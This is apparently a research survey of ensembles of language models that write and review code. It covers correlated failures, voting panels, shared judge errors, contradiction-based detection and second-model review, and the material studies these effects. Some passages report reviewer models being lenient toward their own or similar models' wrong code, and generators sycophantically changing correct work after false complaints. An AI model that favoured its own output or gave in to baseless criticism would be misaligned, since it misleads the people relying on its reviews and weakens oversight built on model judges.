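The launch program is a single, unusual task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. Twelve models wrote five programs for each combination of problem, language and prompt. The languages were Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. One prompt was plain, one asked for step-by-step reasoning and one asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as acceptance testing would.

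To measure whether two programs fail together, they start from the number of tests each one fails. If programs i and j fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of T tests, the number of shared failures expected by chance is $E = F_iF_j/T$. With O shared failures observed, the score is

$$Z = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{\text{Var}}}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

A score of 0 means two programs share as many failures as chance predicts. If each fails 3 of 10 tests, chance predicts 0.9 shared failures. Two shared failures give a score of 1.6, and three give 3.0.

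The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. On edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to 71.8%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. But the score also rises with the number of tests, $T$, because it equals the ordinary correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests but an average of 20.6 edge cases. Dividing each score by $\sqrt{T-1}$ gives correlations of roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases. Failures still overlap more on edge cases, but most of the difference between the two scores comes from the number of tests.

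The choice of model affected correlation most. Correlation scores were 0.36 higher for programs from the same model than for programs from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.80, while some pairs of weak models averaged as much as 2.40. The language had a moderate effect. The prompt had almost none, with a difference of 0.03, so asking a model for an unconventional solution does not replace using a different model.

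### How much reliability the vote added

The same researchers then simulated voting with three and five programs. They define a group's reliability as the share of cases in which the majority passes every test for a problem. Their second measure, redundancy effectiveness, compares the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of the members}}{\text{reliability under independence} - \text{average reliability of the members}}$$

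For example, take one perfect program and two that each fail 3 of 30 tests. The average reliability of the three is one third, because only one passes every test. If failures were independent, both faulty programs would fail a given test with probability 0.01, so the majority would pass all 30 with probability 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The available gain is therefore 0.41. If the faulty programs fail on different tests, the vote passes every test and gains 0.67, which is more than independence predicts. If they share even one failure, the vote fails that test, so its reliability is 0 and voting loses 0.33. To get a stable figure, the researchers add up the gains over many groups before dividing.

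| Programs in the group | Reliability, three | Effectiveness, three | Reliability, five | Effectiveness, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
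| From different prompts | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

A single program's reliability was 0.88. Five programs raised it to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain available under independence.

It isn't clear what the 0.88 measures. By the paper's definition, it should be the share of retained programs that pass every test. But 40.2% of all generated programs were fully correct and the filter retained 59.2%, so that share should be about 68%. Averaging by problem instead of by program could change the figure, but probably not by that much. The 0.88 could instead be the average share of tests passed, if the partly correct programs passed about 63% of theirs. The gain of 0.03 would then be in tests passed, not in problems fully solved. Nogueira and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, so the comparisons between kinds of groups are safer to use than the absolute levels.

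Groups from a single model also have the highest reliability in the table, but the researchers point out that this is a side effect of the filter. Strong models have more programs left after filtering, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs. If a strong model has 80 programs left and a weak one has 20, the strong model supplies 80% of the programs but 98.6% of the single-model groups of three. The strong model's programs are already reliable individually, and voting adds little because they tend to fail on the same tests. In groups of three, all 12 models had higher effectiveness when combined with other models than with more of their own programs.

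Programs that fail different tests can still share an underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. On one problem, which asks how values connect across a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same flaw: they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions without examining the layout. Voting can correct the output on inputs where only a minority of such programs fail, but because of the shared flaw, most of them will probably fail together on other inputs.

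Mixing models did not beat using the best single model. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest effectiveness of any pair, at 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS.

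## Panels of models voting to accept or reject code

A panel of reviewers needs only one program. Each reviewer reads the program alongside its specification and returns a verdict, and a rule combines the verdicts into a decision. Most such rules are thresholds: accept the program if at least k of the n reviewers accept it. If k equals n, a single objection rejects the program. A k just above half of n gives a majority vote, and if k is 1, one acceptance is enough. If each reviewer accepts independently with probability a, the panel accepts with probability

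$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}a^j(1-a)^{n-j}$$

Suppose three independent reviewers each accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 800 are correct:

| Rule | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80 | 40 |
| Any objection rejects | 217 | 2 |
| Majority | 22 | 21 |
| One acceptance is enough | 1 | 98 |

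A majority vote produces fewer wrong acceptances and fewer wrong rejections than a single reviewer. The any-objection rule prevents 19 more wrong acceptances than a majority vote but causes 194 more wrong rejections, so it is better only if a wrong acceptance is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

The best threshold also depends on which kind of mistake the reviewers tend to make. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed 114 correct and 114 faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Eleven of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b wrongly rejected 13.2%, 11.4% and 14.9%. If their errors were independent, a panel of the three would reject 35% of correct modules if one objection were enough and 5% if a majority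 had to object, and it would catch nearly all the faulty modules under either rule.

Panels of lenient reviewers need a stricter rule than majority voting. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student Python programs, rather than judge the programs themselves. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. This veto still let through more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

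A voting rule also has to handle missing votes. About 10% of the judges' outputs in that experiment were unusable, and the majority rule in effect counted them as rejections. As a result, the majority rule misestimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid by as much as 14.8 percentage points. That maximum error fell to 4.8 points after the researchers recovered most of the missing votes. Missing votes barely affected the veto rule, because it counts only explicit objections.

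### Unanimous juries for database queries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the any-objection rule on code in *Vibe Coding on Trial*. They chose it because accepting an incorrect database query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a person can still check a rejected query.

Ullah and Serwadda had 15 open models each write one query in SQL, the standard database language, for each of 82 requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten databases with different contents. The six best models then served as judges. Ullah and Serwadda formed all 63 possible committees of one to six judges and had each committee vote on the 492 queries these six models had written. The judges saw the request, the structure of the database and the query, but not the results of running the query.

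The main score, Youden's J, is the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of incorrect queries accepted. It is 1 for a perfect committee and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. The paper plots the rates and describes them only approximately:

- **One judge:** The best J was just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones.
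- **Two or three judges:** The best committees still accepted nearly all the correct queries, and accepted somewhat less than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best J rose slightly.
- **Four or five judges:** Wrong acceptances became uncommon in nearly all committees, but the committees also rejected more correct queries. The single committee of six continued this trend.

The small gain from adding a second judge suggests that the judges often accepted the same incorrect queries. If each judge accepted 98% of correct queries and 60% of incorrect ones, and their errors were independent, both would accept 96% of correct queries and 36% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.60.

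The best pair was OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which also belonged to the best committee of every larger size. Ullah and Serwadda recommend building committees from the models that write the best queries. However, CodeGemma 7B, one of five models that answered almost every request correctly, was the worst single judge, with a J near or below zero on almost every model's queries. It was still in the best committee of three, so a model's score as a lone judge is a poor predictor of what it adds to a committee.

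The same judge could also be good at checking one model's queries and poor at checking another's. The larger gpt-oss model had a J above 0.8 on queries from CodeLlama 34B, while CodeLlama had a J of about zero on its own queries. Ullah and Serwadda therefore advise testing a committee on code from the model it will review. Their scores for individual models are uncertain because five of the six wrote very few incorrect queries. They also did not test a majority vote, so the experiment can't show whether unanimity was the better rule.

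### Shared errors on exam questions and language tasks

The largest studies of shared errors do not involve code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

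Models from the same company overlapped more, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised the overlap by more than 5 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

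These percentages don't carry over directly to accept-or-reject verdicts on code, because two reviewers who are both wrong about a program always give the same verdict. A panel's accuracy depends on how often its reviewers are wrong about the same program.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also works for yes/no verdicts. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

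$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Two independent reviewers with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time, halfway from 82% to 100%, κ is 0.5. The full version of this measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. Across 130 models answering exam and reasoning questions, more capable models made more similar errors, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

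They also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was correct 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. If the same bias affects code review, a reviewer will accept too many programs from a generator similar to it.

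Kohli's nine judges, which were worth about two independent votes, show the effect on a majority vote. The panel beat its best member on only one of four tasks, none of which involved code:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
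| Which of two responses is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, removing any one of six judges improved the panel. Kohli warns that the correlation between judges may be different in code review.

### Shared errors in verdicts on code

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) applied Kohli's method to code. Seven models judged 3,241 programs that seven other models had written for HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.28, below the 0.39 in Kohli's main experiment, which made the panel equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 82.4% of the programs, compared with 87.2% for the best judge, GLM-5-Turbo.

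Because 80.4% of the programs were correct, accepting every program would have been only two percentage points less accurate than using the panel. Shu's error rates for close and clear votes imply that the panel rejected about 12% of the correct programs and accepted about 42% of the incorrect ones.

Six newer models missed far fewer faults in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), accepting only about 1% of the faulty programs, which were short and written in Python and Java. This may be partly because Farrag's programs contained planted bugs, while Shu's were models' failed attempts at correct code. When Mahmud compared the two kinds of bug on the same 42 circuit designs, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs from models but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A panel tested on planted bugs may therefore miss more bugs in use than its test results suggest.

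Shu's judges split four to three on 16% of the programs, and the majority was right on only 62% of those. Changing one vote could alter the decision only in these cases. In one of them, the program had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It correctly used the formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for n above 1, but four judges rejected it, one of them because of a mistake in its own derivation. A close vote is a good reason to check further, but in 370 of the panel's 569 errors, at least five judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

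Majority voting also brought little gain in Mahmud's circuit reviews. Mahmud used part of the data to select groups of three models from different companies, then tested the groups on the rest. Their majority vote was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single reviewer. The best group chosen in hindsight reached 98.2%.

Reviewers can also share a bias about who wrote the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that all eight judge models tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code, while on average they overestimated the correctness of model-written code. A majority vote among judges with the same bias will not remove it.

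### Possible causes

Proposed causes of shared errors include shared training data, similar designs, reused prompts, difficult questions and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Researchers have tested some of these causes much more thoroughly than others.

Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items. On MNLI, the real majority was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty accounted for 6.8% of that gap. With ten levels of difficulty instead of three, it accounted for 13.5%. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and this measure could miss items that are hard only for language models.

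Changing the prompts had little effect. The panel was still worth about 2.2 votes when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or sampled with more randomness. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that to 1.9.

The evidence is mixed on whether errors are more correlated between related models. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on product labels and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's main experiment the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60.

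Even a different kind of judge can make the same errors as language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. They graded essays, chat replies and other texts, but not code. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from the human labels, because raters can follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention.

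None of these experiments isolates the effect of shared training data or distillation. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid comparing a model with one distilled from it. This rules out distillation within a company as an explanation for their result, but companies could still share data or train on one another's outputs. A causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

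Errors in the specification or answer key can also make code reviewers appear to fail together. In Mahmud's experiment, only one module was misjudged by all 12 reviewers, and its specification did not match the supposedly correct circuit. Farrag found a larger problem when repeating the experiment in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had reported that models often reject correct programs. The released checking code never ran the assertions in one of the three benchmarks, and after a first audit of the labels, counterexamples still exposed defects in 79 programs. When asked to explain and fix any faults, Farrag's reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs with the original programs and scoring. The rate was 5.9% on the audited programs with corrected labels.

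If a faulty program is labeled correct, every reviewer that notices the fault is scored as wrong. Several good reviewers then appear to share an error, so bad labels can exaggerate the correlation between reviewers' errors. Shu's benchmarks can also have bad labels, since Farrag found a case in which MBPP+'s reference solution had the same defect as the program under test.

### Detecting shared errors through contradictions

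When all the models on a panel agree, a user without an answer key can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried to detect shared errors by looking for contradictions between a model's own answers. They used factual statements, reading questions and film reviews, not code.

If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, both accept a false claim with probability

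$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The formula also gives the chance that two reviewers both accept a faulty program. If each accepts 20% of faulty programs and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's acceptance rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Coming from a different family is therefore not enough reason to choose a less accurate reviewer.

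To find shared errors without labels, the researchers asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they must have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false. The researchers call the frequency of such cases the consistency floor, and it is a lower bound on how often both models accept a false claim.

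The method misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two reviewers believe that the median of an even-length list is its upper middle element. Asked about [1, 3], both reject "the median is 2" and accept "the median is not 2". These answers are wrong but consistent. Two reviewers who understood the median would give the opposite answers, which are also consistent, so the method would find no contradictions in either case. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabeled verdicts alone can't distinguish the two cases.

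After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the consistency floor, the minimum share that must be false, was only 2% to 11%. A model that rarely contradicts itself has a floor close to zero, however often it is wrong.

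The researchers also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. On familiar datasets, it ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time. On new datasets, this fell to 64–66%, with 50% being chance. The detector needs labeled examples and access to the models' internals, which commercial services usually don't provide.

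### When a panel still helps

Comparing a panel with its best single judge is a demanding test, because identifying that judge requires programs with known verdicts. A user without them might pick any member of the panel. Shu's seven judges averaged 73.7% accuracy, so the panel's 82.4% was almost nine points better than the average result of picking a judge at random. The panel also beat six of the seven judges. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on MNLI, while its members averaged 67.5%.

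Much of this benefit comes from outvoting unusual judges. The strictest of Shu's judges, Doubao-Seed-1.6, rejected 52.6% of all programs when only about 20% were incorrect. Used alone, it would have rejected many correct programs, but on a panel of seven it had only one vote. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar benefit when models rated the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Groups of two to five judges were less biased on average than single judges, with little further improvement beyond three. Groups whose members also differed in their prompts and rating scales did better still.

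A panel can beat its best member even when its judges' errors are correlated. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they were more accurate than any single configuration.

A vote can't remove a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that this limit applies to using several judges on any task. *CARE* (2026) tries to estimate how much all the judges are swayed by features such as a text's length or formality, and to correct for this when combining their scores. Kohli cites a reduction of up to 25% in the error of the combined scores with CARE, but doubts it can overcome correlations as widespread as those among the nine judges.

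Mahmud found few random errors that could be removed by the cheaper method of asking the same reviewer repeatedly. Three commercial models each reviewed every circuit module five times with some randomness, and gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules. Taking the majority verdict lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points. Changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, instead of an explanation after it, raised the accuracy of three weaker reviewers by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules.

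## What a second model's review catches

Unlike an accept-or-reject verdict, a reviewer's objection identifies what the generator should change, such as code that returns 5 instead of 4 for the median of [1, 3, 5, 7]. An arbiter has nothing to decide until a reviewer objects, so the value of arbitration depends on how many real faults reviewers find and how many false ones they report.

Developers have three main choices of reviewer:

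- the generator itself, in the same conversation, with the request and its earlier reasoning still in view
- the same model in a fresh session, which sees the program but not the conversation that produced it
- a different model, also in a fresh session

A review in a fresh session may help because a model may be biased toward work it has just produced. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) estimates that such a review takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work. Using a different model may help further because two sessions of one model share the same training and may miss the same faults.

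To a fresh reviewer that hasn't seen the original request, the median function that returns the upper of the two middle values looks like a correct `median_high`. But a reviewer given the request might check only the stated requirements and overlook other faults.

### An experiment with 150 planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared these options on ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and then inserted five errors into each. Song ran ten kinds of review, 90 sessions each, and used a program to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

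Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a reviewer reports six faults and two of them match, precision is 33%, recall is 40% and F1 is 36%. Song calculated each score per session and then averaged, so the F1 scores below can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns.

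| Reviewer | Sees the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
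| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a fresh session of Claude was not statistically significant. The fresh session's small lead over review in the original conversation was not significant either. Only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session, and it scored lower. In that pass, Claude was instructed to concentrate on parts it had not yet criticized, which could lower the score by itself.

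On the ten code artifacts, the fresh session of Claude had an F1 of 40.7%, and GPT-5.4, when given the user's request, had 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). Without the request, its F1 fell to 29.8%, which fits the idea that code reviewers need to know what the user asked for. The sample is small, and Song did not test these differences for significance.

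### Combining two reviews

Two reviewers with similar scores may find different errors. In the first run of each condition, the fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, also without the request, found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 (42.7%), significantly fewer.

The comparison with two reviews by GPT-5.4 is less favorable to mixing. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer in this test. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

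Song measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of errors both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found. Here it is 35/85, or 41.2%. The 85 errors are fewer than the 96 expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent. Across all runs, two fresh sessions of Claude overlapped by 52.2% on average, more than Claude and an outside model did. But low overlap doesn't always mean that both reviewers contribute. If one finds 60 errors and the other finds 20 of the same 60, the index is only 33%, although the second reviewer adds nothing.

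The headline figure of 56.7% uses the best of Claude's three fresh-session runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

The measurements are uncertain. Song worked alone, and nobody independently checked the list of errors or the automatic matching. The matcher can count a wrong complaint as correct if it cites the right line. It may also have missed some correct findings, because the material is all in Korean and the matcher looks for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. The records of the same-model sessions contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and calls the rest unverified.

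The planted errors also limit what the experiment can show about choosing a different model, because they don't test for shared misunderstandings. A generator may overlook its own mistake because it misunderstands the task, and a fresh session of the same model may misunderstand it in the same way.

### False alarms

In every kind of review, at least 65% of the findings matched no planted error. The share was lower on code, at about 53% for the fresh session of Claude and 64% for GPT-5.4 with the request. An arbiter therefore has to reject false objections as well as uphold true ones. Suppose 30% of objections are true and an arbiter rules correctly on 80% of both kinds. Out of 100 objections, it upholds 24 true ones and 14 false ones, so 37% of the resulting changes are unnecessary. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an arbiter, because one that rejected every objection would be right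 70% of the time without helping at all.

Reviewers' own severity ratings help an arbiter only modestly. By Song's counts, ignoring all findings that outside models rated minor would raise the share of true findings from 28% to about 33%, but would also discard 30% of the true ones. About 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings, such as a complaint that a real tool doesn't exist, seemed to reflect gaps in the models' knowledge.

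Some unmatched findings may be real defects that Claude introduced by accident. In Farrag's experiment, many apparent false alarms turned out to be real defects. One later check found faults in 39 more programs, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them.

What reviewers are asked to produce also affects how often they reject correct programs. Farrag's reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 2.2 points more when asked for an explanation and a fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* had found a much larger increase, averaging 18.8 points, with older models and uncorrected labels.

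Real mistakes in larger projects are much harder to judge. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had coding agents carry out chains of 20 requests on real Python projects. For each of ten models, they paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed every implementation without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers could write and run their own tests but could not see the hidden ones.

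Seven reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, had a Youden's J of only 0.15. Many of the wrong implementations had already passed the generator's own tests, so they contained mistakes that simple checks tend to miss. Farrag's reviewers, by contrast, missed about 1% of planted bugs in short programs.

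The number of unjustified rejections also depends on how often the generator is wrong. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, Farrag's explain-and-fix rates imply about ten justified rejections and five unjustified ones. Claude Opus 5.5's rates on the larger projects imply about two justified and seven unjustified. An arbiter that works well in the first case could fail in the second.

The GPT reviewers were also more lenient toward their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong ones. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so the difference looks like leniency toward all their own code rather than a specific failure to notice their own mistakes. The difference remained when they reviewed the code in a fresh session.

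### Generators that give in

A false alarm can damage code only if the generator acts on it. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested whether Google's Gemini models act on false alarms. In some coding sessions, simulated users complained about working code without giving a failing case. Four models edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. In a separate test, five models judged whether patches met their requirements. A bare complaint made them reverse 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. Their confidence fell about as much on satisfied requirements as on unsatisfied ones, so the complaint didn't help them find faults.

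Most unnecessary edits are harmless. Cuadron and Gupta falsely told two GPT models that external verification had failed on correct work. The models edited the work about 99% of the time but broke it in only 1.4% and 1.7% of cases. The damage accumulates over a long project. When half of all correct submissions received a false alarm, GPT-5.6 completed 47% of the 20-request chains, compared with 60% when it received messages only about real failures. It completed 44% with no messages, so even this unreliable checker did no net harm.

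A complaint about a particular requirement may be more harmful. Bui had four smaller Gemini models finish a patch, then told them it failed one requirement, and used hidden tests to check whether that was true. Between 9% and 21% of the mistaken complaints led a model to break a requirement that its patch had met. The higher rate could be due to the models, the tasks or the more specific complaint, and no experiment separates these. Reviewers usually give reasons for their objections, which could make a wrong objection even more persuasive.

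Telling the generator to stand firm reduces these errors but also makes it ignore real bugs. With one Gemini model, such instructions left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. Bui instead has the generator write down its main claims and its confidence in each before it reads the criticism. This cut breakages from 9–21% to 0–9%, and three of the four models ended with more correct patches. In a test on reports and calculations, writing the same record after reading the criticism produced less than a quarter of the gain. The study comes from Google and covers only Google's models.

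### What review does to the final code

A review step improves correctness only if it repairs more programs than it breaks. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, f the share of wrong drafts that the review fixes, and b the share of correct drafts that it breaks. The review helps if

$$f(1-p) > bp, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Farrag's reviewers proposed fixes that passed the tests for about 92% of the faulty programs. They also wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, and 28.9% of their edits to those programs failed the tests or did not run. Accepting every proposed fix would therefore break about 1.7% of correct programs, so it would help unless more than about 98% of the drafts were already correct. That threshold is probably lower for other code, because planted bugs in short programs are easy to find and fix.

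Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured fixes and breakages directly on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program without running anything:

| Draft written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
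| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

Using a different model as the reviewer helped when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts and hurt when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, so its success as a reviewer may come from its skill rather than from being a different model. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts by 12.9 points, which suggests that much of the 18.1-point gain from Claude's review came from taking a second look. Claude alone scored higher than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, at about half the cost ($0.23 per task against $0.44).

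In one harmful review, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct program for computing medians over a moving window with a different algorithm that failed. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading the code. The instructions required every reviewer to return a complete program, which may have encouraged rewriting. The generator could not respond to the reviews.

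Coding tools already offer second-model review. *GitHub Copilot CLI combines model families for a second opinion* introduces Rubber Duck, a feature that has a model from another company criticize plans, complex code changes and newly written tests. GitHub measured its effect on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repository tasks, and reported that adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

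In one example, Rubber Duck found a loop that kept overwriting the same dictionary entry, which silently dropped three of four search categories. GitHub doesn't report the size of the gap between the two Claude models or how many false objections the reviewer raised. It also didn't test a fresh session of Sonnet as the reviewer, so the result doesn't show that the reviewer has to come from another company. GitHub (2026) later added Claude reviewers for sessions that use GPT models.

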